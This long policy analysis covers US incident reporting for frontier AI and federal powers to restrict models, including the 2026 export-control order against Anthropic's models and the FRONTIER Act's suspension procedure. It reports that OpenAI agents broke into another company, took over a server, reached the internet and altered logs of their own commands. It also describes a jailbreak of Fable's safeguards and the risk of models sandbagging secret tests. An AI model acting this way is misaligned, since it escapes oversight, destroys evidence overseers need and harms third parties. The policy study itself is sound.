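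The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. Congress made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in the 1970s because its investigators often have to criticize the Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of that department. NTSB investigators can issue subpoenas, take possession of wreckage and recorders, and question witnesses. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts but do not write the conclusions. The NTSB can recommend changes, but it cannot change a rule or fine anyone. Federal law bars the use of its findings on the cause of an accident in damages suits.

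A major investigation usually takes one to two years. After an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan airport in Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB took almost 13 months to issue its final report, which the House Armed Services Committee's *Aviation Safety Bill to Address Factors in DCA Crash* dates to February 17, 2026. The report contained 50 recommendations, but the board had already urged the FAA, within six weeks of the crash, to address the immediate danger by banning some helicopter flights near the airport. Congress was still negotiating its response in October 2026, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

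This system probably deserves some of the credit for aviation's safety record. From February 2009 until the Washington collision, no crash of a US passenger airline killed more than one person. But airlines also gained better collision warnings, simulators, engines and weather data over the preceding decades, and nobody has run a controlled comparison to isolate the effect of reporting. The number of ASRS reports cannot show that effect either, because a rise may mean more danger or just more people willing to report. The better evidence is that investigators have traced particular crashes to particular faults, which airlines and manufacturers then fixed.

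The arrangement also fits AI imperfectly. ASRS protects individuals, who choose to report and may fear for their careers, while the FRONTIER Act and Moran's bill put the duty to report on companies. In the July break-in, the closest counterpart to a pilot was the OpenAI staff member on call when the alert came in on June 27. Neither bill offers that person anything like a pilot's protection.

### What drug side effects show about missing reports

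Medicines have a much larger reporting system. A manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect has 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which receives about two million reports a year. Doctors and patients in the United States may report side effects but generally do not have to.

Most drug side effects are never reported to a regulator. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared reports with an independent count of cases. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. For serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%. Doctors often don't recognize a side effect, assume it is already well known, or don't have time to fill in the form.

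Reporting should work better for frontier AI in one respect, because a few companies run most of the models on their own computers. The logs are therefore in a few places, and a legal duty can cover them. But the victims are in the same position as the doctors, because they may not know that an AI model caused the damage, or whose model it was. A reporting law that applied only to developers would miss incidents that no developer had noticed.

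Incomplete reports can still be useful. In July 1999 US health officials suspended a new rotavirus vaccine for infants after only 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction, and later studies confirmed the link. So few reports were enough because the condition was distinctive and doctors knew how often it normally occurred. An agent that copies its own weights to an outside server would be similarly distinctive. But no realistic collection of voluntary reports would reveal that AI agents had slightly increased the number of ordinary password thefts.

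### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government has already tried using a board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, to investigate major computer security incidents. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, after Russian hackers had entered federal networks through software from the company SolarWinds, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its members, federal officials and private security experts, served part-time. The board had no statute of its own and no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate.

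The Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known investigation concerned a 2023 intrusion at Microsoft, in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The board began its review that August and published its report in April 2024. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed "a cascade of security failures at Microsoft". It also found that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key and had left an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for months.

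The report was more candid than Microsoft's own inquiry, and it prompted the company to announce the next month that it would put security ahead of other priorities and tie part of its senior executives' pay to it. The investigation shows that outsiders can make sense of a complicated failure inside a technology company, though one good outcome does not prove that the approach works.

The board had weaknesses too. Some of its members worked for technology companies, which created conflicts of interest when the board investigated their employers' competitors. It never carried out the SolarWinds review that Biden's order had called for. A company less willing to help than Microsoft could also have refused its requests.

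In January 2025 the new administration dismissed every member of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including this one. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that had broken into several American telephone companies. A departmental memo was enough to end that investigation, and by the summer of 2026 the administration had not revived the board. The NTSB has outlasted presidents of both parties, and the main legal difference between the two boards is that only Congress can abolish the NTSB.

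### Who would investigate an AI incident

The July FRONTIER Act requires reports but creates no comparable investigator. The Under Secretary would have to write a regulation before asking for more information in a report, and would have no subpoena power to follow up on a particular incident. Moran's bill does let the Commerce Secretary issue subpoenas and inspect records to check whether a company has met its reporting duties. An official could use those powers to find out whether OpenAI had reported on time, but they probably wouldn't cover an investigation into why its agents attacked another company.

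*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), by Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that governments combine mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public, as they do in other safety-critical industries. A July 2026 Senate bill would place an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the Commerce Department. If such a board investigated incidents, the investigator and the FRONTIER Act's regulator would be in the same department. Congress took the NTSB out of the Transportation Department to avoid that arrangement.

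Speed would be the hardest part to copy, because a developer might replace a frontier model several times during a two-year investigation. But the inquiry into the July break-in suggests that outsiders can work faster. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site and published about five weeks after OpenAI announced its role. An official investigator could aim for a first report on a similar schedule, much as the NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month, and take longer to determine the causes.

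Investigators would also need the evidence to be preserved. Aircraft carry crash-resistant recorders because the law requires them. The July bill's reporting section does not require developers to keep agents' logs, or a working copy of the model, after an incident. Both matter, because in July some agents had altered the record of their own commands, and the outside investigators could not run the main model to test their own explanations of what happened. A rule to preserve evidence from the moment a developer suspects an incident would cost little, and without one, the evidence might be gone before investigators could subpoena it.

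### Whether anyone would read the reports

The Washington collision supports the skeptics here. Even in aviation, a sector other industries try to copy, collecting records did not ensure that anyone looked for patterns in them. The NTSB examined existing flight data and found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near Reagan airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 cases they were much closer. The FAA had this information before the crash and did not act on it. The board's recommendations included defining a close-proximity encounter and keeping a database of such events, according to Roll Call's *Panels unveil aviation safety text as House sets vote on Senate bill* (2026).

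The proposed AI office would start from a weaker position. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill never mentions CAISI, the government's existing AI testing office, and gives nearly all the work to a new Under Secretary. It also appropriates no money for the new office.

The number of reports should be manageable at first, since few companies train models above the computing threshold. That could change if every escape from a test environment counted. In the July break-in alone, about 1,200 agents used the unauthorized message board. Officials would need to accept one report for a connected series of events and decide quickly which cases needed a telephone call that day. Congress could require both in a paragraph of legislation. It could also set a deadline for the review. Moran's bill does this for one step, giving the Commerce Secretary 48 hours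 to tell congressional leaders about any report of an imminent or ongoing serious risk.

### Narrow definitions and the people who can contradict them

When a definition can be read in more than one way, a company's lawyers will usually prefer the reading that requires no report, and they may do so in good faith. The California official who said that the Hugging Face hack fell below the state's threshold was applying the law as written, and a company would have been more eager to reach the same conclusion. The federal bill also uses terms that can be read narrowly, such as "loss of control" and "materially increased" risk. Penalties do little if the company can show that its narrow reading was reasonable.

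Employees are the people most likely to know that a company has read a definition too narrowly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says that the July bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. That slightly overstates the problem, because anyone, including an employee, could submit a confidential incident report. But the bill does not prohibit a company from firing an employee for submitting one.

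The June draft prohibited retaliation against employees who lawfully reported violations of federal AI law and provided remedies for those who suffered it. FPF notes that California and Illinois go further by requiring developers to tell covered employees about their rights and give them an internal way to raise concerns anonymously. Sen. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, proposed separate federal protection for AI whistleblowers in 2025. Of the possible additions to the July bill, whistleblower protection would probably improve the quality of reports most for its cost, because it needs no new office and gives companies a reason to report before an employee does.

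Some reports may be malicious or mistaken, and an employee could expose secrets while making a report. A confidential government channel reduces the danger of exposure, because a worried employee's alternative is often to go to a journalist.

### Secrets and lawsuits

Incident reports would describe security holes, dangerous capabilities and sometimes exactly how someone stole a model, so a collection of them would be an attractive target for spies. The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to give access only to staff who need the information, but it also allows every state attorney general to ask for copies. That would help states enforce the law, but reports could then leak from many more places. Sending states a short notice first, and technical details only when they need them, would avoid most of that risk.

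Companies also worry that a frank report will become the main evidence against them in a lawsuit. The July bill's reporting section has nothing to prevent this. Moran's bill, by contrast, exempts reports from public-records laws, keeps them out of evidence in civil and criminal cases against the developer, and bars federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. Governments could still act on a report to prevent a danger or to enforce the reporting duty, and victims could still sue using evidence obtained elsewhere.

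Barring the use of reports as evidence in court seems sensible, since it will lead companies to write more openly. The ban on using reports to regulate is harder to justify. If a report revealed that a developer's safeguards failed in a predictable way, officials could respond to the immediate danger but might have to find independent proof before requiring the company to fix the underlying problem. ASRS gives narrower protection. Its immunity applies mainly to penalties for honest mistakes, and the FAA can write new rules based on what pilots tell NASA.

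### Causes that nobody understands yet

Plane crash investigators can recognize a cracked turbine blade and know its effects, but nobody can comparably explain why a model took one action rather than another. Outside investigators rejected even OpenAI's first explanation of its own agents' goals in July.

Aviation once had the same difficulty. When two British Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, engineers did not know that repeated pressurization could tear a cabin apart so soon. They learned this by putting a Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly pressurizing it until it failed. The investigation helped create the shared understanding that later investigators relied on. If the developer keeps the model and gives investigators access, AI researchers can rerun it many times under altered conditions, which costs less than testing airliners to destruction.

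A common vocabulary would also help. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress proposed a voluntary public database of AI safety and security incidents. The House Science Committee's (2026) substitute for H.R. 9333 would have the government develop standard definitions for terms such as "failure mode", "hazard" and "misuse", and categories of flaws for a national database. Without shared terms and categories, one company might record an escaped agent as a security breach and another as a testing error, and nobody comparing the reports would see that the events were alike.

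### What reporting would cost

Industry critics of the June draft objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing duties, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Audits are by far the larger expense. An incident report with three required items costs almost nothing to write, though finding the incident, getting legal review and answering follow-up questions would cost more.

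The closest official cost estimate is for cyber-incident reporting. In its 2024 proposal for the 72-hour rule, CISA expected the rule to cost companies $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion over 11 years. The rule would cover about 316,000 organizations, so the private cost averages around $400 per organization per year, although most would never file a report and those that did would pay far more. That average would not carry over to frontier developers, because their incidents would be more complicated than a typical ransomware attack. But even if reporting cost a developer a thousand times as much, or $400,000 a year, that would be less than half the maximum penalty for a single day's delay.

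Reporting may burden a company's engineers more than its budget. During the first 72 hours of an emergency, the engineers who can explain the incident are also the ones trying to stop it. Moran's bill allows for this by accepting incomplete first reports and requiring supplements later. The July FRONTIER Act permits developers to amend a report but does not specify when they must, so a company could meet its deadline with a few lines and would not have to add anything until an official asked.

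## Restricting a model under existing federal powers

Officials can learn from an incident report that a model is dangerous, but they need a separate power to cut off access to it. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict Anthropic's two newest models, three days after their release, and Anthropic withdrew both from all customers. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so the episode is a good test of what the executive branch can do without one.

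### The June executive order

Officials became alarmed in April, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. By June it had found thousands, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House prepared an executive order in response and invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. An early draft asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release. The version that President Trump signed on June 2 cut the maximum to 30 days.

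*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) ordered officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking skills and let the NSA director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could choose to give the government early access to a covered model and work with officials to pick the "trusted partners" who would get it before the public. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

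That disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and a later clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

### How a rule about foreigners removed the models for everyone

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organizations that defend against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed its safeguards. It identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report.

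At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license from his department. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The restriction applied worldwide, including inside the United States, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

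Americans did not need a license, but they also lost access to the models. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Blocking users abroad would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality, which it had no reliable way to do in real time.

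Many people also use Anthropic's models through other companies' software, which sends requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, warned that the order might also cover a foreign employee using such a tool. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build checks and switched both models off for everyone within hours.

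The full withdrawal therefore depended on Anthropic's lack of dependable identity checks. A developer that had them could have obeyed the same letter by blocking foreigners and continuing to serve Americans. That would not have stopped an American criminal from using the model for an attack.

### The legal authority

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect without the public comment period that a regulation normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Commerce had never used one to restrict anything as broad as all foreign access to a product.

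The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's order also covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, accepts that the worry about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement based on it.

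A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. A Fable user sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, while the model's weights stay on those servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), treated remote use of software as outside its rules if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the rules to remote access. The bill, still pending at the end of June, would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

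Commerce could answer that access may give away some of the underlying technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on another model's replies to a huge number of questions, a method known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would persuade a court. The rules do not treat showing a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer as a deemed export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

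In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers a different argument, that some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, are themselves controlled technology. This could justify a ban on all foreign access only if Fable's safeguards failed to block those answers, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether they did. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the legal framework plausible three days after the letter, before its text was public. The published text weakened this argument, because the letter restricted the models themselves and Lutnick did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

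### What reasons and appeal Anthropic got

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), published by Dawn. He described no evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, says the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow way around the safeguards.

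David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein quotes. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown that the technique made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. It later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration.

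The official explanation came a month later, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". He said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, another part of the department (S&P Global, 2026). But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified a worldwide ban. CAISI may have had other findings, or Lutnick may have acted on something else, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the government's evaluation.

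Anthropic had few ways to contest the decision. It could apply for a license from the department that had just imposed the requirement, or ask BIS to reconsider, although BIS answers to Lutnick. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, so a challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

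### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic negotiated an end to the restrictions. According to people familiar with the talks, cited in a report carried by Fortune (2026), US officials said they would lift the restrictions once the company had addressed their security concerns. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept his distance, which reportedly reduced friction. Who represented the company would have mattered less if the government had published a test for ending the restrictions.

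On June 26, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos again. The permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials had also worried about a Mythos partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern was separate from the Amazon report, and new safeguards on Fable would not have addressed it.

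The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable became publicly available again on July 1. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to watch for security problems and fix them, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models. Anthropic says it also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious ways around those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

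Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The intervention led to a specific fix, although Anthropic's tests suggest that attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. None of the commitments applied to Anthropic's competitors.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

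OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 widely available on June 26. Instead, it gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were, saying it was doing so at the government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company was trying to make the model generally available as fast as it could. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

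OpenAI received a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic had received. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the order to Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. Kessler later said something similar. When asked what would happen if the next company did not come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

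The dates of the staged release also show a limit of this approach, because officials were deciding who outside OpenAI could use GPT-5.6 while the danger at the time came from the company's own use of its models. OpenAI's agents took over an internal server just as the limited release began, and they reached the internet again on July 8, the day Axios reported the approval. Some of them were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model that officials were clearing. No public information shows that the officials knew about any of this.

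### The unpublished framework and the SI Force

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary process, so it was due on August 1. A White House official said on August 3 that the framework had been ready on time, according to The Next Web. The next day, officials went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others. The White House did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

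Reporters pieced together some of the framework's contents. It covers state-of-the-art models that present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). A group of officials from different agencies runs the review, and no single agency is in charge. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's own employees have limited access to it. This limit on employee access is the only part of the framework known to restrict internal use, and it seems to apply for no more than 30 days.

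The framework apparently excludes models with publicly available weights. This exempts some American developers, though they fear that customers will prefer models the government has endorsed. It also excludes the Chinese models that most worry U.S. officials, although a voluntary American process could do little about those.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to underperform on them. The case for keeping the rest of the process secret is much weaker, because publishing who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can challenge it would not help an attacker.

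On October 4, Trump added a new body, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) pointed out that Trump had not said what powers it would have. A president cannot give a task force legal authority that Congress has not given to him or to the task force's members. The FTC can sue companies, but the director of national intelligence has no regulatory role.

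The group adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, which gives it until about mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group first commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of models. The group has since set a deadline for developers to hire outside auditors. Companies have good reason to comply even without a statute, because they saw what happened to Anthropic in June.

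### Other powers the government already has

Export control is only one of the laws that officials could try. The table gives the main ones and their limits.

| Power | What it can reach | What it cannot reach, or only doubtfully |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Transfers of weights abroad; foreigners' access to weights; possibly foreigners' use of a model | Americans' use of a model; weights already published |
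| Defense Production Act | Priority for national defense orders; information about companies' capacity and work | Withdrawal of an unsafe model, which would be an untested use |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Dealings with foreign countries or people after the president declares an emergency | Purely domestic use; "informational materials", which may include a model's answers |
| FTC Act | Unfair or deceptive practices, through investigations and lawsuits | Approval before release; quick action without a court |
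| Binding directives from CISA | Civilian federal agencies' computer systems | Private developers and their other customers |
| Military procurement rules | The Pentagon's own suppliers and contractors | The public's access to a model |

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War, mainly to secure supplies for the military. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the act to make developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. The act could probably support a similar reporting rule again, which would fill part of the gap in federal incident reporting, but a later president could revoke that rule too.

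Emergency economic powers are better suited to restricting foreign customers. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so the government has a precedent for cutting off remote access. But according to the Harvard Law Review essay, these powers are an even weaker basis for the Anthropic order than export law. Congress has barred the president from using these powers to restrict informational materials, and Legion LegalTech argues in its lawsuit that a similar protection covers Fable.

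The FTC protects consumers in the United States and could sue a developer that lied about its safeguards. It has obtained strong remedies in other AI cases. In 2021, for example, the photo company Everalbum settled a case by agreeing to delete models it had trained on users' pictures. But the FTC would have to show deception or a likely substantial injury to consumers, and its investigations often take months or years.

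CISA can move faster, but mainly within the government. It could tell civilian agencies to stop using a dangerous model, as its parent department did in 2017 with antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The Pentagon can also drop a supplier, and early in 2026 it labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a decision the company is fighting in court. Neither step would stop banks, hospitals or criminals from using a model.

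None of these powers fits the July break-in well, because it involved an American company running its own unreleased model on its own computers. Prosecutors could have opened a criminal investigation and asked a judge for a warrant, but no regulator had clear power to order OpenAI to stop the test.

### The administration's case that current law is enough

The administration's defenders can point to the speed of its response. Anthropic released the models on a Tuesday and had withdrawn them by Friday night, without a hearing, a new agency or a vote in Congress. When Lutnick cleared Mythos for its first group of users, Commerce spokesman Benno Kass said the department had done its work "in just two weeks". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote on June 30 that government and industry had "worked together in a way we have never seen before", quoted in Axios' *Trump administration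 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Kessler told the House that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". His argument has some force, because a 2026 statute's definition of dangerous models might be out of date by 2028, whereas an official with a broad power can respond to whatever appears. The threat of that power may also be enough to make companies cooperate. OpenAI changed its launch without an order, and Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model.

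But the government's speed in the June episode doesn't show that it acted correctly. Nobody has shown that the withdrawal prevented an attack, and it stopped organizations from using Mythos to find flaws before attackers did. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss also set back allies' cyber capabilities.

The speed also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company obeyed the order within hours, although it might have beaten it in court. A developer with less to lose, or one that objected on principle, could ask a judge to block the next order. If the government lost, other companies would be much less likely to comply with its requests, because they would know it could not enforce them.

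### The case that June made a statute urgent

Critics draw the opposite lesson from the same 18 days. Bullock writes that the government was apparently caught by surprise and had to rush out a heavy-handed response that gave the company no due process. He thinks this is a serious problem even if the restriction was justified.

Anthropic says it worked with the US government and others for weeks before the launch, and that together they spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Officials therefore already knew the model, and were surprised in June only by a new way around its safeguards. Testing before release, which the MONITOR Act would require, cannot find every such technique, so the government would also need some power to act after release.

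The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. The public could read Lutnick's letter only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on June 16. Other developers could not learn from it which safeguards would have been good enough. Rep. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone.

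Two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, were uneasy too, and joined two Democrats in sending Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether other available models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and who in the administration would decide when access could resume. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies. At the July hearing, Kessler answered that is-informed letters do not necessarily need the interagency review that license applications get, but he did not address public notice in that answer.

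The critics do not agree on a remedy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" because he expects it to be arbitrary and burdensome. He would probably object to a licensing statute too. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override, partly because it fears that a president could use the current system to favor allies. Even on the night it lost its models, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

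The critics have the better legal argument. Lutnick wrote on June 30 that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, four weeks after an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Congress has not authorized such approval or set a standard for it.

Congress could remove some of the legal doubt without a full frontier AI law by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. But officials would still have no clear way to stop Americans from using a dangerous model, and a company in Anthropic's position would still have no right to see the evidence against it.

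## A statutory power to suspend a model in an emergency

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would fill both of those gaps. Under the July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model for Americans as well as foreigners, and would have to show the developer the evidence. The power would cover training and internal use as well as deployment, so it could have applied to the research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It would also apply to any company that has begun training a frontier model, whatever its revenue.

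### What the Secretary would have to find

An order requires a finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a large-scale harm as the bill defines it. The bill treats such a risk as imminent if it is "present or impending", so the risk must be imminent but the harm need not be. A model that could give terrorists real help with a pathogen arguably meets this definition today, even if officials know of no terrorist who plans to use it. A court might insist on a stricter reading, and the bill gives no minimum probability that would settle the matter.

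The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for measuring such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. But the section does not require anyone to publish methods, so a Secretary who published none would not have to include an assessment. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but does not have to follow the advice.

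*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that officials could see many incidents but act only on large ones. That is partly right. A model that kept breaking into small companies' servers would trigger incident reports, but officials could not suspend it unless they also found a risk of catastrophe. They could make that finding before a catastrophe happened, though, and a small break-in may be good evidence of what the model could do to a hospital network.

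An order can cover all of a model's use or only part of it. For example, the Secretary could bar new anonymous accounts, block the writing of attack code, or allow the model to run only with a particular safeguard. The order must state what would end it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. Anthropic did not get this in writing in June. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Without that rule, a developer could avoid the order by retraining the model slightly and releasing it under a new name.

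### How long an order lasts and who reviews it

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger were too imminent, and would then have to explain why in writing.

If the Secretary served a provisional order on March 1, the developer would have until March 11 to request a hearing. The Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide, so if the developer asked on the last day, the decision could come as late as April 10. The provisional order would expire by April 15. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before then, with the full written finding. The final order would last 90 days, until about July 14, and the Secretary could renew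 it any number of times by making a new finding on current facts.

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show "adequate evidence" and give the developer everything the department relied on. The section makes no exception for classified evidence, which may discourage officials from using their best intelligence. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer, so the department would in effect judge its own order.

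Courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let a provisional order expire after 45 days, a court might never examine it. Commerce's June restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a statutory order of the same length would probably have gone unreviewed too. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days but could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. A sensible amendment would let the developer ask a judge for relief after two weeks, which would still leave the first days of an emergency to the Secretary.

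The Secretary must send each order to Congress within three days but has to publish only final ones. The public might therefore learn of a provisional order only when a product stops working.

A company that disobeyed would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. That is more than twice the average daily revenue of a developer at the "very large" threshold, although the biggest companies could afford it for a while. Executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty for willful violations, which is up to 10 years in prison.

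Section 8 would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. A developer could ask a court to declare any restriction that broke this rule unenforceable. This would stop some improvised orders, but officials could avoid the limit by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could give the same reason.

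### The Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI Act draft

Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill with Moran to create a competing emergency power on July 23, the same day that *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported the FRONTIER Act's introduction. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) would require large developers to maintain the technical means to shut a model down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The bill is separate from Kennedy's Senate proposal.

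| | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, acting through CISA |
| Trigger | Present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred outside testing |
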